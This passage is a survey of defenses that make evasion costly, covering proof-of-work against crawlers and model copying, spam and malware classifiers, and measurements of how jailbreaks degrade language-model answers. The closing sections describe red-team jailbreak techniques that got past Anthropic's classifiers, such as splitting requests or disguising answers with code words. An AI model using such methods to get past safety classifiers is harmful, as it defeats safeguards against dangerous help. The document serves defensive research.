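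The computation itself is very cheap for a crawler. In August 2025, Ormandy, in *Anubis*, estimated the cost of getting a pass to every site that used the program. Ormandy took the project's 11,508 endorsements on the software site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of sites. The default puzzle needs 2¹⁶, or 65,536, hashes on average, and a small cloud computer that Google offers free of charge managed about 2²¹ a second. The whole job would take

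11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ ≈ 360 seconds

or six minutes a week. Ormandy reckoned that the bill would not reach one cent a month until several million sites used Anubis.

This assumes a crawler solves one puzzle per site and keeps the pass. A crawler that spreads its requests over many internet addresses might need more passes, but the rough speeds in Zakaria's *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (2026) suggest it could manage the extra computation. Zakaria assumes a purpose-built program computes 50 million hashes a second and a browser script computes 500,000. The last row of the table applies the same speeds to the next level of difficulty.

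| Difficulty (leading zeros, in base 16) | Average number of hashes | Purpose-built program | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.0013 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.34 seconds | 34 seconds |

Here *g*, the attacker's speed advantage, is about 100. At difficulty 5, one computer running a purpose-built program could solve a million puzzles in under six hours. People wait longer than the computing time because the page has to load both before and after the puzzle. Zakaria puts the wait at one to five seconds for difficulty 4 and five to fifteen seconds for difficulty 5.

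The Linux kernel project's website, kernel.org, no longer has a puzzle difficulty that deters crawlers and still suits ordinary visitors. Its administrator, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, reported evidence that bots were solving puzzles at difficulty 5, and that at difficulty 6 the site was usable only for "extremely patient people". The bots came through large numbers of home internet connections, and the administrator thought they might be passing the puzzles to a central group of faster computers.

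Anubis had helped for a while, according to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*. Because the puzzles take so little computation, most of the benefit probably came from requiring JavaScript. A crawler's programmers have to meet that requirement only once, and each later visit takes almost no resources. A site that attracts less attention than kernel.org may benefit for longer, because nobody has a strong reason to adapt a crawler to it.

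### Charging people who copy a model

Operators of websites and e-mail servers know little about a stranger's intentions, but the owner of a machine-learning model can sometimes learn more from a user's queries. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries to a model and trains a copy on the answers. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, made users solve a puzzle before reading each answer, with harder puzzles for users whose queries had revealed more.

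To estimate this, the owner trains a group of "teacher" models, 50 or 250 in the experiments, and has them vote on each query. When the teachers disagree, the answer reveals more about the training data, so the query adds more to the user's running total. The server compares that total with what an ordinary user would have after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

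The team tested the scheme on several image-recognition models. These are the results for one that reads handwritten digits and is right 99.4% of the time:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Total time before | Total time after | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 10,000 | 73.6 seconds | 83.9 seconds | 98.4% |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 seconds | 21,283 seconds | 98.7% |
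| Copier with computer-generated images | 2 million | 14,375 seconds | 276,904 seconds | 95.2% |
| Copier with real images of digits | 8,000 | 58.9 seconds | 67.1 seconds | 99.5% |

The copier who uses unrelated photographs takes almost 300 times as long, while the ordinary user waits 14% longer. But the copier who uses real digits waits hardly any longer and gets the best copy. Even the ordinary user's answers are enough to train a copy that is 98.4% accurate. The defense therefore mainly slows people who lack suitable data, whatever they intend to do with the answers. Dziedzic and colleagues note that attackers may not be able to collect such data. Handwritten digits are easy to find, but for a model trained on confidential medical records, finding suitable data could be the hardest part of the attack.

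Some of the attackers tested knew about the defense. One chose queries that looked cheap, which lowered the price but usually made the copy less accurate. Another knew the exact cost of every query in advance but gained almost nothing, because suitable images differed little in cost.

Fake accounts are a more obvious weakness, because each new account starts with a total of zero. The team answers that an attacker has to solve puzzles on every account, and that the owner could set the puzzle difficulty for each query separately without keeping a total, though it did not test that version. Thomas and colleagues paid a few cents each for Twitter accounts. At that price, splitting queries across accounts would be cheap wherever the model's owner does not check new users.

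### What to charge, and who pays

A uniform price is simple and doesn't require the defender to judge anybody. A varied price can spare most honest users, but it gives attackers a reason to imitate the people who pay less. Laurie and Clayton also expected mixed schemes to be very complex and fragile. A varied price is most promising when imitating an honest user takes effort, as it does for a copier who would first have to collect confidential records.

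Requiring computation for each attempt is convenient because nobody needs a bank account, but people's computers differ widely in speed. Laurie and Clayton noted that ten seconds of work on a fast desktop computer could take an hour or more on a handheld one. Puzzles that depend on the speed of a computer's memory narrow the gap to about four to one. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest proof of elapsed time, which makes a processor wait instead of work. This saves energy but needs special hardware.

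A fee doesn't depend on the speed of the sender's computer, as a computing requirement does, and stealing a machine doesn't automatically supply the money. But honest people would have to pay too. In slides on their calculation, Laurie and Clayton estimated that one cent per e-mail would total about $91 billion a year. Dwork and Naor proposed charging money only for approved bulk mail. The sender would pay a fee, and a trusted agent would use a secret shortcut to compute the answers quickly. Because the fee was meant to deter junk mail rather than cover costs, they suggested passing it on to the recipients, whereas spent computing time benefits nobody.

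The third thing a defense can require for each attempt is human effort. A CAPTCHA asks visitors to do something easy for people and hard for computers. Anubis does the reverse, as Ormandy points out. A CAPTCHA protects a site only while solving it with software and hiring someone to solve it both cost more than access is worth.

Charging for each attempt often burdens people other than the attacker. When a spammer uses stolen computers, their owners pay for the electricity. On a site with Anubis, people with old phones wait longest, and those with text-only browsers or JavaScript turned off cannot get in at all, which Iaso regrets. Zakaria estimates that visitors would lose about 230 years of human time every year if they solved ten million puzzles a day at two seconds each.

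The defender can also reduce the harm from each request. It's FOSS notes that crawling kernel.org page by page uses more resources than downloading a complete copy of the code, which is free for anyone. A charge of a fraction of a cent is unlikely to deter crawlers that ignore the free copy. Borisov reports in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* that the site is considering offering fewer pages for crawlers to visit and limiting the most demanding operations for anonymous users.

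## Detecting what an attack cannot do without

A puzzle or a fee places the same burden on the sender whatever a message contains. A detector can penalize evasion itself if it looks for things the attacker needs. Spam has to persuade somebody to buy, and malware has to do something harmful on the victim's machine. An attacker who can get past the detector only by making the spam less persuasive or the malware less harmful will reach more victims but gain less from each.

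### Spam has to sell something

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) called the message the spammer's "Achilles heel". Graham argued that spammers had gotten around every other barrier but still had to deliver a sales pitch, so they could not easily evade a program that recognized it.

Graham trained his filter on about 8,000 messages, half of them spam, by counting how often each word appeared in each half. The filter uses these counts to calculate the probability that a message containing a given word is spam. For each new message, it combines the fifteen probabilities farthest from 50% and blocks the message if the result is above 90%. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages.

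Graham argued that even spammers who knew exactly how the filter worked would have to make their messages look like the recipient's ordinary mail to get past it. That would leave room for little more than a neutral sentence and a link, which few people would find exciting enough to click. By Graham's figures, spam already drew at most 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for mailed catalogs. He expected a further drop to put many spammers out of business.

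A year later, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) described the two ways to beat such a filter, adding innocent words or using fewer suspicious ones. Disguising the suspicious words had backfired. "Viagra" had a spam probability of 98.48% in Graham's filter and "V1agra" had 99.98%, because hardly anyone uses the misspelling in ordinary mail. Rewriting the message could work, but a mortgage seller would have to avoid "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage", along with every substitute that earlier spammers had used. Graham wrote that spammers' software couldn't do this rewriting because "It would take AI to do that."

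Language models can now rewrite a sales pitch for almost nothing, so the labor of rewriting no longer protects the filter. The other half of the argument, that a duller pitch sells less, still holds whether a person or a model writes it. But Graham had not measured how much less, and in an interview with Haskins for the magazine *;login:*, he treated the response rate to low-key spam as an open question. If the rate proved high enough to be profitable, the filter could follow the link and examine the website, since the pitch has to appear somewhere.

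### Innocent words are almost free

Graham had seen spammers add random words and passages from books to their messages, with little success. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested how well carefully chosen words would work. They trained two common types of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both types give each word a weight, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold.

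Innocent words can therefore cancel out suspicious ones. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the words in a sales pitch add up to 16. Thirty innocent words with a weight of −0.25 each bring the total down to 8.5, and the filter lets the message through with the whole pitch intact. (These numbers are invented.)

Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through:

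| Test messages the spammer sends to the filter first | Words needed, naive Bayes filter | Words needed, maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

A naive Bayes filter treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, much as Graham's did. A maximum entropy filter sets all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. When nobody was attacking, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. But it gave some words very large negative weights, so a spammer who could test it needed fewer words to beat it. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million messages through, though even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

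The choice of words matters a lot. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, and a spammer using common English words usually needed more than a thousand of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites the paper as finding that random or common words don't work against a naive Bayes filter. But the spammer who used the 112 words in the table also had no access to the filter and still chose better words.

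Graham also tested a different kind of filter than Lowd and Meek did, one that learned from a single person's mail. Graham recommended a separate filter for each user, partly because spammers would find it hard to tune their messages to all of them. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all of Hotmail's users because each had labeled too few messages for a separate one. A spammer can more easily guess which words look innocent in everyone's mail than which look innocent in a stranger's.

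The result shows a weakness in Graham's argument. Spammers lose sales when they remove sales language, but they lose almost nothing by adding harmless text, which leaves the pitch unchanged. If a filter counts innocent words as evidence that a message is not spam, spammers have no reason to give anything up.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. Attacks by spammers who could test the filters reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After the researchers retrained the filters on the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack, because the innocent words that spammers had overused no longer counted as innocent. Retraining works only while defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Defenders can also use game-theoretic models to try to account for the spammer's response when they choose a filter.

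### Counting only signs of harm

Another remedy is to use a monotonic classifier, in which adding features can never lower the suspicion score. In the invented example, each of the thirty innocent words would have a weight of zero or more, so adding them could not bring the total below 16.

To state this exactly, describe each program by a list *x* of features, with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. Write *x* ≤ *x*′ if no feature in *x*′ has a lower value than it has in *x*. A classifier *f* is monotonic if

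*x* ≤ *x*′ implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′)

If attackers can only change features from zero to one, a program that the classifier detects will stay detected after any number of changes. The guarantee holds even if they know every detail of the classifier, so it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. But it depends on choosing features that attackers can't easily change from one to zero.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues made that choice for Windows malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). They examined the 13 categories of features in an earlier classifier and judged whether a malware author could easily add each feature, remove it, or do both. They kept all or part of eight categories. File operations, for example, are easy to add, because a program can read a file and ignore the contents. They are harder to remove, because ransomware has to read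 and write a victim's files to encrypt them. The team dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can easily switch to others.

The team had to redefine some features. A malware author can easily strip a digital signature from a program but can hardly get a trusted company to sign malware, so the team used the absence of a trusted signature as the suspicious feature. Many malware authors also use a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents. The team used a single feature for the presence of any packer, because an author could turn off a feature tied to one packer by switching to another. An author who uses a packer presumably needs it to hide something, and giving it up would make the malware easier to recognize.

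About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained. The team tested the classifier on more than a million programs that the scanning service VirusTotal had examined between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained it on earlier scans and tested it on the scans that came next. On average, it detected 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false positives. An ordinary classifier that used all the features detected 74.6% with 0.9% false positives. The difference averaged about 13 percentage points and ranged from 8 to 20 depending on the date.

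Incer and colleagues call this loss the cost of security. The ordinary classifier's 74.6% applies only when nobody is trying to evade it. According to earlier work they cite, an attacker who knew such a model could evade it by changing five features on average. The monotonic classifier's 61.9% should hold against any number of the changes that the team judged easy. This follows from the design if their judgments about the features are right, so they did not test it by attacking the classifier. They admit that a malware author could probably find another way to do what a removed function did, though it might take some effort.

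Combining the two classifiers avoids much of the loss in detection. The team flagged a program if either classifier did, and made each one stricter to keep overall false positives at about 1%. On one test date, the combination detected 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotonic classifier caught 56%, down from about 62% on its own, and attackers can't avoid that detection with easy changes. They can still evade the ordinary classifier, which caught the other 17%.

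In late 2018, Microsoft similarly added monotonic models to the ordinary ones in its antivirus service. The models ran on Microsoft's servers, so the company had a chance to watch attackers test against them. The monotonic models detected less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models missed. The ordinary models had apparently been missing a good deal of malware because it also contained harmless features.

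Microsoft's experience also casts doubt on an assumption behind the Berkeley team's feature list. Incer and colleagues presumed that attackers could not get a trusted signature, but Microsoft describes several malware families that carried valid ones. In many cases, the attackers had impersonated a real business to obtain a certificate. The Berkeley team trusted only well-known signers with a clean record, which should exclude most certificates obtained this way. However, a certificate stolen from one of these signers would make malware look less suspicious and break the guarantee. Microsoft's monotonic models avoid the problem by ignoring signatures.

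*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies monotonic models to records of what a program does while it runs. The record only gets longer, so extra harmless activity cannot lower suspicion. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a neural network that has no negative weights, then relaxes the restriction to regain accuracy. Any negative weight that returns could again let attackers use harmless features to make malware look less suspicious.

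### Features that malware cannot change alone

A monotonic classifier handles additions to a file, but attackers can also delete or replace parts of it. A detector can withstand these changes better if it accounts for which parts the attack needs. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the attack. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses malicious PDF documents as its test case. These often run harmful code when opened.

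The team found the conserved features by experiment. They removed one component of a malicious PDF at a time and opened the result in a sandbox. If the document still behaved maliciously, the attack did not need that component. They then replaced each remaining component with one from a harmless document and tested again. Only eight of the 6,087 features in one detector were conserved. Most of the eight concerned JavaScript code or the instruction to run something when the document opens. Another was the part of the file that lists its pages.

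A standard statistical method for selecting the eight most useful features chose only three of these eight. It selects features that separate malicious documents from harmless ones, and many of those, such as a missing author name, result from attackers' laziness and are easy for them to fix. An attacker has to keep the list of pages, but that feature does little to identify malicious documents because it is common in harmless ones too.

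Tong and colleagues used the conserved features to improve a common training method, in which a designer simulates an attacker who alters the features of malicious files until the detector misses them, retrains the detector on the altered examples, and repeats. Because the simulation works on lists of features rather than real files, it can produce "malware" that has lost its harmful code. The team prevented this by not letting the simulated attacker change conserved features.

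They tested the detectors with EvadeML, a program that alters real PDFs and checks in a sandbox that they remain malicious. The table gives the share of 100 malicious documents for which EvadeML found no version that evaded the detector.

| Detector | No special training | Simulated attacks | Simulated attacks with conserved features fixed | Training on EvadeML itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (document structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
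| Hidost (document structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate (content, measured values) | 2% | 100% | Not defined | 96% |
| PDFRate (content, present or absent) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Conserved features made a large difference for the two detectors that examine a document's structure, while the detectors that examine content resisted EvadeML without them. Fixing the conserved features still helped the last detector in the table by restoring most of the accuracy on ordinary documents that it had lost with simulated attacks alone. The method does not apply to the version of PDFRate that uses measured values, since the team defined conserved features only for properties that are either present or absent.

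Training on EvadeML itself looks about as good in this table, but it did not prepare the detectors for other attacks. Against an attack that only adds features, most detectors trained on EvadeML caught nothing, while those trained with conserved features caught everything. A monotonic classifier with the same features would have been immune to that attack by design. However, an attack that puts malicious code into harmless documents got past many of the detectors, and Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on document structure may be inherently hard to protect.

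The team tested a detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features. EvadeML never evaded it, but the detector made too many mistakes on ordinary documents. When it flagged 4% of harmless documents, it missed 11% of malicious ones. A simple check for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false positive rate.

Conserved features alone also failed against a custom attack on PDFRate. The attack exploited a bug in how the detector read files, which kept it from recognizing conserved features that were still in the documents. A detector that relied only on those features caught none of the malicious documents, while one that used all its features, and was trained with the conserved ones held fixed, caught 98%. A feature that an attack may need, such as JavaScript, helps only if the detector can recognize it, so designers have to test the program that extracts the features as well as the choice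 of features.

Expert judgment was not a reliable substitute for the sandbox experiments. When the team fixed only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might have done, SL2013 resisted EvadeML every time but Hidost did so only 53% of the time. Fixing all seven of Hidost's conserved features raised its rate to 100%.

### When a detector is certain to hold

Incer and colleagues asked which features an attacker can easily add or remove. Gimenez and colleagues turned that question into a general theory. They start with a list *M* of the transformations available to an attacker, such as adding an unused section to a program. They write

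*P* ≤ *P*′

if the attacker can turn program *P* into program *P*′ with transformations from the list. Mathematicians call such a relation a preorder. Some pairs have no order because the attacker can't turn either program into the other. Others go both ways, because the attacker can make a change and then undo it.

Let *φ*(*P*) be the features of program *P*, *f* the classifier's score and *τ* the score at which it reports malware. The detector is robust if, whenever *P* ≤ *P*′,

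*f*(*φ*(*P*)) ≥ *τ* implies *f*(*φ*(*P*′)) ≥ *τ*

Under this definition, a detector that catches a program also catches everything the attacker can turn that program into, no matter how many changes are made or how large they are. Most guarantees for image classifiers cover only small changes, but malware authors can make large ones.

By Proposition 1, a detector is robust if its classifier is monotonic and no transformation on the list can lower any of its features. This means avoiding features that measure proportions. An attacker may be unable to remove text from a program but can easily add more, which lowers the share of every character that the new text doesn't contain, though it doesn't lower the count of any character.

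Proposition 2 is the converse. Any robust detector can be rewritten as a step that transforms the features, followed by a monotonic classifier. That step can output the detector's own verdict as the new feature. Because the detector is robust, no listed transformation can change the verdict from "malicious" to "harmless", so the feature can never decrease, and a classifier that repeats it is monotonic.

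So designers with the right features lose nothing by restricting themselves to monotonic classifiers, but they still have to find those features. Sometimes an expert can identify them. For example, if an attacker can replace one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls while the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. Incer and colleagues had used the same idea when they combined all packers into one feature. Gimenez and colleagues also built a system, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of altered malware.

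They compared detectors on two sets of features: EMBER, a standard set of several thousand, and a set of 40 they had chosen because an attacker without the malware's source code would find them hard to reduce. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

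| Classifier | Features | Accuracy | Malicious programs that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest (votes of many decision trees) | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
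| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |

With the 40 features, the monotonic network has the guarantee of Proposition 1, and no attack on it succeeded. But no attack on the ordinary network succeeded either, and the ordinary network is 21 points more accurate. This experiment therefore gives a designer little practical reason to accept lower accuracy to get the guarantee, and Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest. However, the attacks were short, and the attackers could see only the detector's output. A patient attacker might evade the ordinary network, but could not evade the monotonic one with the listed transformations.

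With EMBER's features, the monotonic network did worse against attacks than the ordinary one. An attacker can lower many of these features, so the condition in Proposition 1 fails and its guarantee doesn't apply. A designer who applies a monotonic classifier to existing features without checking whether an attacker can lower them may lose accuracy without gaining protection.

The guarantee holds only for the transformations on the list. The 40 features are safe if the attacker can't edit the source code, which is often true of criminals who rent malware from its developers. The developers can edit it, and could remove some of the functions that the detector counts. Gimenez and colleagues say the list needs updating as attackers acquire new abilities. ERDALT learns from 1,033 examples of altered malware instead of using a written list, and Gimenez and colleagues do not claim certainty for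 it. About 4% of the programs in the test got past it.

### Malware that checks where it is running

Chen and colleagues, like the SCARECROW tool, disguise ordinary machines as analysis machines. Malware authors must then choose between checking for analysts, which keeps their malware inactive on the disguised machines, and skipping the check, which lets analysts observe it running.

The benefit of a disguise depends on what malware still does when it holds back. In Chen and colleagues' tests, only 656 samples, about 11% of the malware, did less on disguised machines, and many of those remained partly active. One of these, a variant of the program behind the Storm botnet, unpacked two files on an ordinary machine, ran one of them and switched off the Windows firewall. On a disguised machine, it unpacked nothing but still switched off the firewall. Under a real debugger, it quit without changing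 anything.

The team ran the 656 samples again and counted their attempts to contact other computers. The samples made 5,717 attempts on an undisguised machine. The disguise prevented 70.5% of these, and a real debugger prevented 99.2%. Chen and colleagues had imitated only a few signs of a debugger, so a more thorough disguise could presumably prevent more attempts. *SCARECROW*'s much higher success rate also suggests this, although that rate covers only malware already known to be evasive. Neither disguise stops malware that never checks for signs of analysis.

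Counting samples may understate the benefit, because some malware spreads much more widely than the rest. Chen and colleagues found 101 of their samples in the records of a network of decoy machines, which had logged 68,912 sightings of them. The 69 samples that held back under a debugger accounted for 94% of those sightings, though this may not be typical because only 101 samples were in both collections. The disguise also slows programs very little. It adds about 15 microseconds to each call to the few Windows functions it intercepts, and ordinary programs seldom call them.

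*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) reports that checks for virtual machines became less common in malware, probably because virtual servers became widespread, while checks for debuggers became more common. This suggests that false signs of a debugger will stay useful longer than false signs of a virtual machine, at least while few ordinary machines carry false debugger signs.

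Treating the check itself as evidence of malware would make the dilemma harsher, because an author who checked to avoid exposure would then risk detection. It would also produce false positives, since the same study found that these techniques do not reliably show that a program is trying to evade analysis. A detector could instead count a check as one suspicious feature among many, as a monotonic classifier does, and wait for other evidence before blocking the program.

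## Making a jailbreak degrade the model's answers

An attacker who disguises a request to get it past a classifier also makes it harder for the language model to interpret. The model has to decode the request before answering it, and sometimes has to disguise the answer too, whereas disguised malware runs the same way as the original. If this extra work makes the model's answers worse, the attacker has to give up some answer quality to evade the classifier.

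The loss in answer quality would matter most for requests that need careful reasoning, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. A single wrong step can make long instructions useless, and someone who needs the model's help may not be able to find the mistake.

### Why a disguise can make a model reason worse

A model may misunderstand a disguised question. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, rewrote logic puzzles in roundabout ways meant to leave the answers unchanged. In navigation puzzles, for example, they added detours that cancel out, such as walking 6 km north and later 6 km south. GPT-5 solved 64% of the original navigation puzzles and 44% of the rewritten ones. Across four kinds of puzzle, GPT-4o lost an average of 47% of its accuracy on the rewritten versions, GPT-5 lost 27% and o4-mini lost 22%.

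These averages probably overstate the effect of wording alone. One rewritten family puzzle replaces "brother" with "sister-in-law's husband", which could also mean the husband of a spouse's sister. Some number puzzles replace each number with a hash, which a solver must decode before looking for a pattern. The navigation puzzles have neither problem, but models still did much worse on them.

Disguises also tend to make a request longer, and length alone can make a model's answers worse. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens (word fragments), Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Blank spaces lowered accuracy too, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.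 Among commercial models, adding blank spaces lowered GPT-4o's score on school mathematics by 7 to 8.5 points but raised Gemini's by 6 to 9.

Models may also check their work less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same problems alone and alongside irrelevant material, such as long passages of Shakespeare. The models wrote up to 74% less reasoning when the irrelevant material was included. For Qwen3-32B, the Shakespeare shortened the reasoning before the first possible answer by 12% and the reasoning after it, where a model would normally double-check, by 36%.

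To test whether the added text caused this directly, the team cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again. The model stopped reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when it saw only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so the added text must have caused the difference.

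Less reasoning doesn't always make answers worse. The 74% cut was in Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning on science questions, where its accuracy fell by less than one point. When the team ran two other models many times on some mathematics problems, most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard problems, apparently because easy ones need little checking.

Having to disguise its answer places another burden on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Guo and colleagues, who found that models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason while writing in it. A model might avoid this by reasoning in plain language first and encoding only the result, but a classifier could then read the reasoning.

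### The jailbreak tax

None of the experiments on puzzles and long inputs used a jailbreak, so they can't tell a designer how much an attacker loses. The usual measure of that is the jailbreak tax, the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when somebody jailbreaks it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define it as

jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Here *B* is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse such questions. *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on only the questions it answers, because the tax measures the quality of the answers, not how often the jailbreak works.

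For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 500 out of 1,000 problems, and 300 of the answers are right. (Only the 93.9% is real.) Then *J* is 300/500, or 60%, and the tax is

(93.9 − 60) / 93.9 ≈ 36%

In the profit formula, the chance of success *p* is 50%, and the value *V* of a success falls to about 64% of what it would have been.

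The tax can understate how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers. This happens if the jailbreak gets answers mainly to the easier questions, which makes *J* too high. It also happens on multiple-choice tests, where a model can score points by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 79.2% on a biology test with four options per question. A jailbreak that left it guessing at random would lower its score to 25%, a tax of only 68% even though its answers would be useless.

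### The first measurements

Wei and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this can count useless answers as successes. They repeated a published attack that had reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own scoring method, StrongREJECT, gives refusals a zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are.

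A low score could still mean that the model was unwilling to help rather than unable. To measure ability alone, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose developer had removed its safety training. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to reduce answer quality the most.

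StrongREJECT relies on a language model to judge harmful answers, and a convincing answer can be wrong. Nikolić and colleagues instead used harmless questions with known answers to make the first systematic measurement of how much jailbreaks degrade answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems, and some harder mathematics. They made models refuse these questions by instructing them to or by training them on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and rewrote mathematics problems to be about bombs or drugs. As a control, they wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check that an odd subject did not itself cause mistakes.

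They tested eight attacks, and the tax ranged from almost nothing to about 92%. Some of their main findings were:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that directly undo the instruction or training to refuse | Little or no loss |
| An attack in which another language model rewrites the request (PAIR), on school mathematics | Loss of about 91% for Llama 3.1 70B |
| Attacks with similar success rates | Often very different losses |
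| Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | Similarly high losses for most attacks |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Loss of up to 26%, with some attacks getting answers over 99% of the time |
| Harder mathematics | No consistent increase in the loss |

A model with more parameters, the numbers it learns in training, is usually more capable. For most attacks, however, the largest Llama model did not have the smallest tax, which suggests that greater capability does not protect a model against it.

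The result for PAIR is hard to reconcile with that of Souly and colleagues, who named it among the few attacks that were "genuinely effective". A likely reason is that rewriting can change the question. A rewritten request for harmful advice may still bring useful advice on the same subject, but dropping one number from a mathematics problem changes the answer. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in some tests not to change the question itself. One attack with that instruction still reduced accuracy on the hardest mathematics by more than 40%, so altered questions may not explain the whole loss. Where they do explain it, the tax measures how badly the attack garbled the request and has little to do with how well the model reasons.

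### Judging answers together with requests

A defender can try to increase the loss in answer quality by making the easy disguises fail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such an effort at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. Red-teamers, who attack systems to help developers find weaknesses, got past it by splitting harmful requests into harmless-looking pieces or by getting the model to phrase its answer so that it looked harmless on its own.

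Cunningham and colleagues tested two of these attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, which are taxes (relative drops in accuracy) of 56% and 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over chance, and the second removed about half.

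Anthropic calls the difference between the two attacks concerning, even though losses of this size might seem reassuring. If one disguise degrades the model's answers so much less than another, somebody may find a third that degrades them even less.

The company replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then repeatedly checks the answer in that context while the model writes it. Suppose a request sets up a code word for a chemical. The model can use an ordinary code word with little effort, and the answer may look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. A classifier that has also read the request can work out what the word means. To get past it, the attacker needs a disguise that the model can interpret but the classifier can't, even though both have read the same instructions.

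Red-teamers looked for jailbreaks that would work on eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. An answer was detailed enough if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. A serious vulnerability therefore had to evade the defenses and still produce answers of a minimum quality.

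| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by red-teamers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one screening first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Probe that screens first, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

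The exchange classifier cut the vulnerability rate by more than half, but two vulnerabilities are too few to establish that it is harder to break. If the first two systems had been equally easy to break, chance alone would have produced a split at least this favorable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The later systems support the result. In total, the three systems that judge requests and answers together had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand.

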